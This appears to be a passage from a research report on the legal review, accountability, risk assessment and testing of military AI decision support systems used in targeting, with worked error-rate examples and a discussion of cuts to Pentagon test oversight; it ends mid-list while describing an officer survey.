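Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts this among the few rules of the law of armed conflict that also apply in peacetime. The ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons* recommends a review as early as possible, and in any case before use. Reviewers may have months with the software and access to its test data, so they could give a commander some of the confidence she cannot get from her screen.

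It is less clear whether a DSS needs a review at all, because it destroys nothing by itself and, on a narrow reading, would count as office software. But Article 36 also covers means and methods of warfare, and *Keeping up with conflict*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, describes reviews as covering weapons in the widest sense and how forces use them. On that reading, software that nominates people for attack is part of a method of warfare, while software that schedules truck repairs is not. Map displays and civilian-harm estimators fall in between. One sensible test would be whether a fault in the software could change whom or what the force attacks.

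An Article 36 review assesses a DSS in general, so it cannot clear each strike in advance. Wolf suggests that using a system with an extremely high rate of false positives may amount to an indiscriminate attack if operators do not correct its mistakes. Reviewers would therefore need tests of the software and its operators working together. Many systems would probably be acceptable only in some conditions, so the most useful review would list those conditions, including the terrain, the type of target, the lowest acceptable score and the checks that people must make.

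An update can put a review out of date. If reviewers clear a vehicle detector for open country at a minimum score of 0.9, and the supplier then retrains it, their tests no longer cover the software in use. An officer could also put the review out of date by lowering the minimum score to 0.7.

According to *Keeping up with conflict*, the ICRC considers the duty to review ongoing. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, says academics still debate whether a DSS needs another review after each update, and recommends that the Australian armed forces publish which events would trigger one. It adds that suppliers can change abruptly, citing the US government's termination of a federal contract with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, which led to litigation.

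A full legal review after every weekly update would be unworkable, but reviewing only "major" versions would let the supplier decide which updates are reviewed by how it numbers them. Engineers could instead rerun an agreed set of tests after each change and ask lawyers to review the system when the results fall outside set limits. This approach would still miss any new fault the tests do not cover, and it would fail entirely if an ally updated a shared system without telling its partners.

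### The case for relying on a proven error rate

Commanders have long acted on intelligence they could not inspect. A battalion commander may receive a two-line summary, written by an analyst in another country, of a report from an informant whom a case officer vouches for but whose name she never learns. If she may lawfully act on that summary, it is hard to see why she may not act on software because nobody can follow its calculation. The informant may be convincing but motivated by a grudge, whereas testers can try a classifier on a thousand buildings whose use they already know. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires verification of targets and does not mention explanation.

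In the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024), Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin argue that commanders already understand traditional intelligence production too poorly to supervise it well. They add that commanders are even less able to challenge an algorithmic black box, so AI makes an existing weakness worse. One could equally conclude that the law has long tolerated this weakness. Wolf sees no inherent reason why a decision support system must make more false identifications than people do, and Wood and colleagues cite a general defence of deferring to such systems under certain conditions.

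The argument holds only if the error rate applies to the decision at hand. Testers must have measured it on the version and settings in use, in similar conditions, and against evidence that did not come from the system. They also need the error rate of the people the system replaces or assists. A system that gets 8 per cent of its nominations wrong would be more accurate than analysts who get 20 per cent wrong, but less accurate than analysts who get 4 per cent wrong.

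High average accuracy would still not end the duty to verify. Suppose a system is right about 95 of every 100 command posts it reports, and a ten-minute drone flight over each site would expose three of the five mistakes. If a drone is available and the target can wait, it is hard to argue that the flight is infeasible. A lower error rate reduces the benefit of such checks, and under Wolf's test it can make some of them unnecessary. But a commander cannot skip an easy check of one building just because the system is usually right about others.

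An error rate is also less useful for judging proportionality. Testers can compare predicted civilian deaths with actual ones if the deaths are counted, but no test can establish whether four deaths are excessive for destroying one radio mast. The commander has to make that judgement, and she needs to know what the estimate includes.

A commander who has a relevant error rate, the source records for the case and time to make the obvious checks has better grounds for a strike than an informant's word would give her. The opacity of the model's internal calculation is then a minor legal problem. This argument is much weaker for a system that shows only a score, because its users cannot tell whether it was tested under the conditions they face.

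### Who answers for a wrong strike

A state is responsible for the wrongful acts of its armed forces, whatever tools they use. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a humanitarian journal, expressly applies this principle to acts that involve AI. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, which focuses on autonomous weapons, ties the state's responsibility to the commander who authorises their use. It attributes the difficulty to older gaps in the law, including uncertainty about the legal effect of a mistake. If forces bomb a clinic because they honestly believe it is a barracks, it may be unclear whether the state has broken the rule of distinction. An opaque recommendation makes it harder to decide whether that belief was reasonable.

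Criminal liability is narrower. To convict a commander of attacking civilians, prosecutors generally have to prove intent or, in some courts, recklessness. An honest belief in a wrong recommendation will often be a defence, although military disciplinary law may still punish carelessness.

Command responsibility, under Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, covers a superior who knew, or should have concluded from the information she had, that subordinates were committing or about to commit a breach, and who failed to take feasible steps to stop or punish it. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a breach, so the doctrine does not make a commander guilty of a software error. It could apply to a general who learns that his targeting staff are unlawfully approving target nominations without reading them and lets them continue.

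Many people can contribute to a wrong strike, from the engineer who chose the training data to the commander who approved the attack, and each may have reasonably relied on the others. If nobody can reconstruct how the system produced its output, investigators may be unable to determine whose contribution led to the mistake.

Personal liability could make a commander more cautious, leading her to ask for another source or refuse the strike. But if she dismisses a warning that a building hides a rocket team, and rockets then kill her soldiers, investigators will see in the log that she overrode a certified system. If she approves the strike and the warning proves false, she can cite the certification in her defence. An officer who mainly wants to protect herself may therefore defer to the system. She has less reason to do so if she expects investigators to ask what she checked, because following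 the recommendation would then be a weaker defence.

Good records would help those investigators. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), on the Australian Defence Force, warns that people under pressure drift from assessing evidence to confirming a recommendation, and calls for auditable decision support for high-stakes outputs. It also traces the need for human judgement in targeting to Article 36, but that article concerns weapons reviews, and the duty to verify targets is in Article 57. Anyone judging a commander by the reasonable commander standard would need an audit trail that preserves both what she could see when she decided and what she approved.

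### Australian policy and a ninety-second decision

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) prohibits transferring accountability to a technology. Each AI-enabled capability must have an "Accountable Officer", a role that passes to different people as the capability moves from design to service. The officer must document and accept the capability's risks and limits, and communicate them before handing it over. The policy's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, so a commander who approves a strike may not be the Accountable Officer, although she remains accountable for her own decision.

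The policy also requires AI to be "explainable", but only in the modest sense that the relationship between inputs and outputs must be traceable and people must be able to interact with the technology meaningfully. For the building at the edge of town, tracing the inputs could reveal the eleven-day-old radio traffic and the shared informant without any account of the model's reasoning. However, The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force*, an article on electronic warfare, questions how the duties of traceability and accountability will work in practice.

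Under the policy, personnel are to seek legal advice as early as possible about AI "in a weapon system" and establish at which stages of its life a review is necessary. This goes further than the single review at acquisition that the article in The Cove attributes to the policy. But the policy does not specify which updates would require a new review, and it is unclear from the wording whether a DSS separate from any weapon is covered.

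The article in The Cove describes a commander who receives a recommendation at 02:47 from an AI model supplied by an ally. An allied intelligence team she has never met has studied the target for sixteen hours, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. She has ninety seconds to decide, and her legal officer has thirty seconds to advise her. She asks him whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, checks with the allied intelligence staff, and authorises the strike. It goes as planned, but six months later she still wonders by what standard she made the decision. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet contain a standard for this situation.

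Under one set of procedures proposed for units to try, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the state of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each before authorising the strike. Staff would flag recommendations from recently updated models or from data they could not verify, and riskier strikes would need approval from a second authority. The legal officer would ask five set questions, including whether the force can verify the target independently of the AI.

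That last question comes closest to the duty in Article 57. Reading out "0.94" adds little if nobody knows what the number means. Five questions in thirty seconds leave six seconds each, so the procedure can work only if staff do much of the verification and prepare most of the answers before the ninety seconds begin. The article also notes that officers can say no.

Australia's allies use different phrases for the human role. The same article quotes a January 2023 US directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. British policy of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, require clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies how much a commander must know about a recommendation before accepting it. The ICRC's public position gives this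 more weight. Zhou (2024), one of its legal advisers, argues in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* that the way these systems function challenges people's ability to exercise judgement at all. States are not bound by the ICRC's view, but parties to the Protocol must fulfil its duty to verify whichever phrase their policies use.

### More targets, all of them lawful

Better verification would not remove every legal worry, because a DSS could increase destruction without any unlawful strikes. Shereshevsky (2026) makes this argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, drawing on work with the lawyer Yuval Shany. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on military objectives but does not require forces to attack them all. Forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. Shereshevsky and Shany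 call this the principle of restraint, and fear that faster target production will erode it.

Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If each strike were expected to kill one civilian, expected civilian deaths would rise from 100 to 18,250 a year, even if each strike were proportionate by itself. Commanders assess proportionality attack by attack, so they might never consider whether the total is lawful.

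Target production may also affect how much verification the law requires. If software saves analysts' time, a force could spend that time on checking, which would make more checks feasible. If it uses the time to attack more targets instead, checking delays other strikes. Under Wolf's cost-benefit test, the force could then cite its own faster tempo as a reason to check less. This possibility is a good argument for reading "feasible" more strictly.

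One remedy that Shereshevsky and Shany consider is a tighter rule of proportionality for strikes assisted by a DSS. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would struggle to define high value, and that the rule might encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians. Where most intelligence passes through some kind of software, the rule would also cover almost every strike. A force might abandon a helpful system to escape the stricter limit.

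Shereshevsky presents the argument as theory, not as an empirical finding. He leaves open whether a force without a DSS would destroy much less in a bitter urban war or would attack as widely as its human staff could manage.

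## Commanders' risk assessments before and during an operation

A lawful attack can still be too risky, so before ordering one, a commander has to estimate how likely it is to go wrong and how much harm that would do. Armed forces have written procedures for this, but they work best for hazards whose causes people understand. They are not well suited to a decision support system that nobody can follow.

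### Risk management in US Army doctrine

The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021) sets out five steps for leaders: identifying the hazards, assessing them, developing controls and deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, implementing the controls, and supervising and evaluating.

A hazard is a condition that could hurt people, damage property or degrade the mission. The manual breaks it down into a source, a mechanism and an outcome, such as a wet road, a vehicle that hydroplanes and a crash into a tree. Software hazards can fit the same pattern. For example, a detector trained only on summer images (the source) might mistake snow-covered farm trucks for rocket launchers (the mechanism), leading to a strike that kills a farmer (the outcome).

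To find the original hazard, leaders keep asking why until no logical answer remains. With an opaque detector, they may get no further than "the model gave the truck a high score", which doesn't identify the cause. This weakens the next step, in which leaders are supposed to design controls around the reason for a hazard. If a unit knows that snow confuses its detector, it can switch the detector off when it snows. If it knows only that the detector sometimes errs, it has to guard against errors everywhere.

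Staff rate each hazard for probability and severity. Death, mission failure and "unacceptable collateral damage" all count as catastrophic. The two ratings together give the level of risk:

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
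| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Only two of the probability levels have numbers, and these are rough. Without proper controls, a "frequent" event will happen given about 500 exposures to the hazard, and a "likely" one given about 1,000. The manual's examples include heat injuries, roadside bombs and aircraft hitting wires, so a staff must decide what counts as exposure to software. If each recommendation is one exposure, a system that nominates a wrong target once in 100 times is well above the "frequent" rate. Under the matrix, its uncontrolled use in lethal targeting would be an extremely high risk, even though many people would call software that is right 99 per cent of the time reliable.

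Controls are meant to lower that level. The Army prefers engineering controls, which remove a hazard at its source, to rules and protective equipment. For a DSS, an engineering control could be retraining the model. A brigade usually cannot do that, so it has to rely on rules about when to use the software and who checks it. After choosing controls, the staff rate the hazard again to find the residual risk. The new rating is valid only if soldiers carry out the controls. If the form lists human review of every recommendation as a control, but in practice reviewers have only 20 seconds for each, the commander has accepted more risk than the form shows.

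### Who may accept the risk

Under ATP 5-19, a U.S. Army manual, the responsible commander sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk she is willing to accept. Anyone who finds that the available controls will not bring a task within that tolerance must pass the decision to the next level of command. Whoever then decides should have both the authority to accept the risk and the resources to reduce it. The manual leaves command policy and regulations to establish who may approve what, and does not match each level of risk to a rank.

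Suppose a division lets battalion commanders accept medium risk but reserves high risk for brigade commanders. A strike on the wrong house would be catastrophic. If the battalion staff rate such a strike "unlikely", the risk is medium and the battalion commander can accept it. If they rate it "seldom", the risk is high and the decision goes to brigade. The manual describes an unlikely event as "possible but improbable" and a seldom event as "remotely possible". Accident records can help staff choose between these ratings for a familiar hazard, but a newly updated model may have none. The rating, and therefore who decides, may then depend on the staff's general impression of the software. A superior who sees only the word "seldom" also cannot tell whether the rating is based on 3,000 trials or on the supplier's marketing.

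The manual distinguishes deliberate from real-time risk management mainly by the time available. In deliberate risk management, a group works through all five steps and records them on a standard worksheet. In real-time risk management, which usually takes place during an operation, soldiers may have time only for a quick mental or verbal assessment. During planning, opacity makes the evidence about a system hard to apply to the coming mission, and once the operation begins, it can hide changes in conditions.

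Practice may fall short of this doctrine. One article published by the U.S. Army concludes that the risk process is not working effectively in planning and suggests that units may not be taught enough about it. Another describes trainers asking why a staff kept failing to anticipate where it would take losses. A staff that struggles with familiar hazards is unlikely to assess the risks of an opaque model any better.

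### Collateral damage estimation

Collateral damage estimation is a forecast of the harm an attack would do to civilians and civilian property. In outline, the staff confirm what the target is and look for people and buildings within range of the weapon's effects. They consider whether a smaller warhead, a different angle of attack or a different time of day would spare them, then estimate the casualties that would remain. If the estimate exceeds what the commander may accept on her own authority, a higher headquarters decides.

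A DSS can help with much of this, such as mapping clinics or counting people who enter a building. The estimate still depends on the staff having identified the target correctly. For example, the staff may expect a strike on an enemy vehicle to kill one bystander. If the vehicle is actually carrying a family of four, the strike will kill five civilians. If the staff are 90 per cent sure of the identification, the expected number of civilian deaths is 1.4 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5) rather than one.

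The Army's manual treats probability and severity as independent measures, which works well for hazards such as a wet road but less well for targeting, because a misidentification both makes the strike a mistake and raises the civilian toll above the estimate. Staff could give the commander two estimates of the civilian toll, one assuming the identification is correct and one assuming it is wrong. To combine them, the commander needs to know how likely the identification is to be wrong.

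### What a clean test record tells a commander

Before an operation, her best evidence on this usually comes from test and evaluation. The figures in this and the following examples are illustrative and do not describe any fielded system.

A system that makes no errors in 300 trials may still have a true error rate above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent, and less when *p* is higher, so statisticians give about 1 per cent as the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound.

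A system that made no errors in the 300 trials could still have an error rate of 1 per cent, which would mean about 10 wrong nominations on average in an operation with 1,000 recommendations. There could also be none, because 1 per cent is an upper bound rather than a best estimate. A single error in the trials would have raised the bound to about 1.6 per cent, or 16 errors in 1,000 recommendations.

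Testers need far more trials to meet a stricter standard. They would need about 1,500 trials without an error to show, with the same confidence, that a system errs less than once in 500 times, the Army's rough mark for a "frequent" event. They would need about 3,000 to show that it errs less than once in 1,000 times. Probasco and colleagues note that enemies try to conceal their most valuable capabilities, which are often rare, so testers may not have enough examples.

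The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Suppose 280 of the 300 trials took place in open country and 20 among buildings. For an operation in open country, the upper bound is still about 1 per cent. For an operation in a town, only 20 trials are relevant, and no errors in 20 trials gives an upper bound of about 14 per cent. The overall result of no errors in 300 trials does not show this difference.

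A commander can learn even less from testing about the reliability of forecasts of what people will do. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. They suggest that software should report past frequencies instead of bare predictions. For example, "unrest followed in 90 per cent of the cases in which observers had seen certain indicators" is more informative than "there is a 90 per cent chance of an uprising", which sounds like knowledge of the future. A commander who is given the frequency can ask how many cases there were and whether hers is similar.

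### Judging whether the trials resemble the operation

Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes decisions under certainty, risk and uncertainty. Under certainty, the outcome follows from known inputs, as in calculating where a shell will land. Under risk, several outcomes are possible, but past data support reasonable estimates of their probabilities. Under uncertainty, people do not reliably know the probabilities or even the full range of outcomes. A test result applies to decisions under risk, and it stays useful only while the operation resembles the data and the probabilities remain stable. Capable enemies try to disrupt these conditions by changing their patterns once they realise someone has noticed them.

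Conditions can also change without enemy action. Probasco and colleagues note that models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the COVID pandemic changed people's habits. They also warn against using software tuned to one dialect of Arabic to judge public sentiment across the Middle East. Operators can sometimes, but not always, see performance decline. They may recognize a false alarm when a drone takes a closer look, but if the software misses a rocket launcher, they have nothing on the screen to check.

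No two operations are identical, so the commander has to decide which differences matter. She can reason about this if the software is transparent. For example, if she knows that a detector finds vehicles by their engine heat, she can expect trouble on hot afternoons and with vehicles that have been parked all night, but she need not worry about a new coat of paint. If she does not know what the detector responds to, she cannot rule out paint, season, camera height, road surface or many other things. Testers face the same problem when they choose which conditions to try.

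The detector could even have learned to rely on a feature that nobody thought to list. Suppose every launcher in the training images stood on ground that its crew had cleared of bushes, and the model learned to find the clearings. It would do well in trials on a range where crews also clear the ground, but fail against an enemy who hides launchers in barns. It might also flag building sites. Every officer involved could think the trials and the operation were alike and miss the difference that made the detector fail.

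An explanation of the model might expose such a fault, but varied testing can too. If the error rate stays steady when testers try launchers with and without clearings, in two seasons and in several countries, the commander has some reason to expect the same elsewhere. This is a practical answer to opacity, but it takes many trials. Three hundred trials spread evenly over ten kinds of conditions leave only 30 for each, and no errors in 30 trials gives an upper bound of almost 10 per cent on the error rate under those conditions.

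### Errors with a common cause

Ten errors in 1,000 recommendations may be scattered or may occur together. A smudge on one image spoils one recommendation, but a shifted map grid, a new decoy or a faulty update can spoil every recommendation that depends on it.

Suppose the system issues its 1,000 recommendations in 100 batches of ten, and on average 1 per cent are wrong. If the errors are independent, there is almost no chance that all ten recommendations in any batch will be wrong. Now suppose instead that each batch has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes all ten wrong, and that there are no other errors. The expected number of errors is still ten, but the chance of at least one completely wrong batch is about 63 per cent. If the commander uses a faulty batch for a coordinated attack, her forces could hit ten wrong buildings before she learns about the first.

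A common cause also makes a test record less informative. If testers ran their 300 trials on 30 days, ten a day, and faults tend to affect whole days, the record is closer to 30 independent trials than to 300. The upper bound is then almost 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A commander should therefore ask how many trials the system passed and across how many separate occasions, sites and software versions.

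When a wrong target comes to light during an operation, the staff need to know what else the same fault affected. If they can trace the error to an outdated map, they can hold back the other target nominations that used it. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the error is isolated or more will follow. Suspending the whole system is the cautious response, but it could leave troops without warnings over a fault that affected only one unclear image.

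### The same flag in changed conditions

Once the operation is under way, the question narrows to the vehicle on the screen. Suppose 5 per cent of the vehicles in an area are hostile. A detector flags 90 per cent of the hostile vehicles but also 2 per cent of the others. Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with the strength of new evidence for it, gives the probability that a flagged vehicle is hostile:

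(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70

Of 10,000 vehicles, 500 are hostile. The detector flags 450 of these and 190 of the other 9,500, so about 70 per cent of its 640 flags are correct.

Then it starts to rain, farmers cover their loads with tarpaulins, and the false alarm rate rises from 2 to 6 per cent. The detector still flags the same 450 hostile vehicles, but it now also flags 570 that are not hostile, so only about 44 per cent of flagged vehicles are hostile. The commander sees the same flag as before, perhaps with the same score beside it.

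The meaning of a flag can also change while the detector works exactly as it did in testing:

| Illustrative situation | Vehicles that are hostile | False alarm rate | Flags per 10,000 vehicles | Flagged vehicles that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 5% | 2% | 640 | 70% |
| False alarms rise | 5% | 6% | 1,020 | 44% |
| Enemy withdraws | 1% | 2% | 288 | 31% |
| Enemy reinforces | 9.3% | 2% | 1,020 | 82% |

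In all four cases the detector finds 90 per cent of the hostile vehicles. When the enemy withdraws, most of the remaining vehicles are civilian, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. Reports that the detector is "performing to specification" would be true but would not help a commander judge how likely a flagged vehicle is to be civilian.

A rise in the number of flags from 640 to 1,020 could mean either that false alarms have increased or that the enemy has brought in reinforcements. The commander should trust each flag less than before in the first case and more in the second. She can tell the two apart only with evidence from outside the detector, such as reports from ground patrols or a close look at a sample of the flagged vehicles.

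The change also affects the estimate of civilian harm. The strike in the earlier example would kill one bystander if the vehicle is hostile and five civilians if it is not. The expected number of civilian deaths is about 2.2 if the probability that the vehicle is hostile is 70 per cent, and about 3.2 if it is 44 per cent. If nobody notices the change in false alarms, the collateral damage estimate on the screen stays at one.

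### The time available for each recommendation

Checking every item the system flags would solve much of this problem if there were enough reviewers. Ten reviewers working 12 hours each have a total of 7,200 minutes. If the system flags 1,000 items, they have 7.2 minutes for each, assuming no breaks, handovers or discussion. If two people must check each item independently, each has 3.6 minutes. At 5,000 items with one reviewer each, the time falls to less than a minute and a half. Press reports from recent wars describe much shorter reviews.

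Seven minutes may be enough to look at a video clip and consult a map, but not to send a drone, wait for it to arrive and watch a courtyard. If a proper check takes half an hour of a reviewer's time, the team can complete 240 in the 12 hours, about a quarter of the 1,000 items. Someone then has to decide whether the other 760 get a quick glance, wait until tomorrow or drop off the list. If nobody does, the reviewers effectively decide for themselves by speeding up.

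Average times also don't show how long hours of repetition affect people. According to the U.S. Army manual, it takes "an extraordinary degree of discipline" to avoid complacency in repetitive tasks, and soldiers tend to neglect controls after a long period without accidents. The manual also states that too little planning time may lead to accepting greater risk. Planners who expect 1,000 items can calculate the time available for each before the operation, then ask for more reviewers or limit how many items the system may send them.

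### A commander's options and what they cost

A commander who doubts a system's outputs can, without switching it off, use it for fewer tasks, ask for a second source, require a higher score or reject the recommendation. Each of these options exposes someone to a different risk.

Narrower use keeps the system within conditions for which there is good evidence. In the example with 280 trials in open country and 20 among buildings, the commander could allow it only in open country. She could also let it suggest where a drone should look but not which vehicles to strike. If she limits it to open country, her analysts have to cover the town without it, and they may be most overworked there. She also has to notice when the operation leaves open country, for example when a convoy enters a suburb.

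Checking flagged vehicles with a second source can raise the share of targets that are hostile. Suppose false alarms have risen and 44 per cent of flagged vehicles are hostile. If a drone crew confirms 90 per cent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the others, about 88 per cent of the vehicles it confirms will be hostile. But the crew would miss one hostile vehicle in ten, others would drive away before the drone arrived, and the drone would be unavailable for other tasks. The check also adds little if the tarpaulins deceive the drone crew as well.

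If a commander demands a higher score before acting, she will get fewer false alarms but miss more hostile vehicles. Suppose the stricter threshold lowers false alarms from 6 to 1 per cent and detection from 90 to 60 per cent. About 76 per cent of flagged vehicles would then be hostile, but the detector would miss 200 of the 500 hostile vehicles instead of 50. The extra 150 might carry the rockets that hit her own troops or a nearby village. A higher threshold helps only if scores still separate hostile vehicles from civilian ones. If civilian trucks under tarpaulins score 0.97, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 will not exclude them.

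The harm from refusing a system altogether depends on what replaces it. If analysts working alone would wrongly identify 120 of 1,000 targets, and the system with human review would wrongly identify 60, refusal means 60 more mistakes. Deaths from those mistakes are as serious as deaths from a software error, but a headquarters may never connect them with the decision not to use the system. Refusal can still be right if the system's error rate comes from tests in different terrain.

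Army doctrine allows a commander either to use the system or to reject it. The U.S. Army manual defines an unnecessary risk as one that does not contribute meaningfully to the mission or that needlessly endangers lives or resources. It adds that commanders "need not be risk averse" and may accept even high risks if the benefits exceed the costs. Rejecting a system that is demonstrably better than the alternative could also be an unnecessary risk. Either way, the commander still has a legal duty to verify targets.

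### CSET's proposed safeguards

CSET recommends five measures for units that use such systems: limits on use, qualifications for operators, a continuing cycle of unit certification, a responsible AI officer in the unit, and records of incidents and harm.

Probasco and colleagues compare the limits on use with rules of engagement, which commanders already tighten or relax as an operation develops. They add that deployment should be reversible, so that a commander can adjust or end it when changing conditions would affect the system. This links deliberate risk management to real-time risk management. During planning, the staff can agree on what will trigger a review, such as a software update, a new type of decoy or a move into a town. An officer can then order the review during the operation without having to prove that the system has failed.

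Certification applies to the whole unit, because a good system and qualified operators can still fail together if, for example, the night shift has half the staff. The researchers want assessments to be frequent if not continuous, with data scientists or operations analysts examining logs of how the system performs. Suppose the analysts pick 50 flagged vehicles at random and have reviewers check them against other sources. If the system works as planned, about 35 should turn out to be hostile, but if the false alarm rate has risen to 6 per cent, only about 22 should. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. At half an hour each, the checks would take 25 of the 120 reviewer hours in the earlier example. That is a lot of time, but it would give the commander evidence of whether the system is still working as planned, which no single flag can provide.

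The responsible AI officer would resemble the weapons safety officers that some units already have. The officer would teach colleagues about the system's weaknesses, pass on news from central organisations and report mishaps. Through these reports, one brigade could warn another that tarpaulins confuse the detector, so sharing them offers some protection against failures with a common cause. Probasco and colleagues also want armed forces to consider publishing some reports, which might prevent harm in other militaries and in civilian life.

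All five measures concern people and organisation, as Probasco and colleagues say explicitly of their own proposals. They do not make the model less opaque. They give the commander more ways to find out when it is failing, but they depend on someone learning what was really at the target. An incident log records the errors that people notice, so it can easily leave out objects that were wrongly flagged as targets and then burnt beyond recognition in an attack, as well as enemy vehicles that the system never flagged.

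### The state of US military testing

A commander cannot run hundreds of trials herself, so she depends on testing done before the system reached her. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests examine whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions, while developmental tests help engineers find and correct faults earlier. A Department of Defense guidebook (2025) on developmental testing of autonomous systems covers continuous testing and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It also covers quantified risks and certification for particular tasks, which would be more useful to a commander than a single pass mark.

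As this guidance appeared, the Pentagon cut back the office that provides an independent check on weapons testing. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee how the armed services test major weapon systems. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites as the reason an internal review that identified redundant and non-essential functions affecting how quickly the department could deploy the best systems.

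Sources count the earlier workforce differently. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) says the plan cut the budget by almost 80 per cent. Authorised civilian positions have since partly recovered, from 30 in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

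The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Not all of this fall means weaker oversight, since Breaking Defense reports that some programmes had been cancelled or merged. The office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some others. Published totals do not show how many of the programmes are decision support systems.

The officials who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had received more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, which they thought raised the risk that troops would receive systems with undocumented shortfalls. A stopped support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They particularly fear that the services could use fast-track acquisition to avoid some tests. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the officials' office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes in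 February 2026. Software that changes every few weeks might well be acquired this way, and would then need repeated testing.

These findings are about lost capacity and the staff's own judgement of risk, so they are weaker evidence than a count of faulty systems that reached troops. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Former officials quoted by Defense One thought the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions but might not affect safety. The services also still conduct their own tests. However, Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the office had not submitted an overdue report to Congress on how the changes affected its testing.

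Further cuts may follow. Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, a second-hand account based on the American outlet Responsible Statecraft, mentions a proposal to cut the office's 2027 budget by two thirds. On 30 July 2026 the office also restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. Authorised personnel with a military access card can still read them, but outside researchers and allied officers without a card have lost an independent source on how well American systems perform.

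The policies also need improvement. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, such as involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and getting continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven, partly with five and not at all with one. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office dated 12 August 2026, the department and the services had not yet addressed any of the recommendations.

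A separate Pentagon office, which oversees the responsible use of AI, is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which summarises another GAO report. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI strategy remained incomplete. Owen Daniels of CSET told the newspaper that the shortage could make it harder to teach service members about AI. He said they need to know a system's limits because they will decide when to use it.

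## What officers say in surveys

Most commanders depend on tests that other people have run, but surveys can indicate what they would want to know about a system before trusting it and which risks would put them off. The few surveys of serving officers mostly cover military AI in general, including autonomous weapons, rather than decision support systems alone.

### An earlier case: drones

Soldiers can distrust a technology for reasons other than opacity. In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald published a study of how US troops on the ground viewed drones. Their respondents included joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College wrote in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that these troops trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when ground forces were under fire. Others,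 especially drone operators, disputed the findings. Macdonald and Schneider published a longer version in the journal *Security Studies* in 2019.

Human crews fly these drones remotely, so the soldiers were not reacting to an opaque calculation. Their preference depended on how much danger the troops were in. A survey that finds distrust of AI therefore can't show that opacity is the cause unless it compares opaque systems with transparent ones.

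### Nine scenarios for war college officers

The most detailed evidence on officers' trust in AI comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the armed forces draw their generals and admirals. Most respondents were aged 36 to 55. They read about a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. Each officer rated nine versions of this scenario from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

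The versions differed in nine attributes:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
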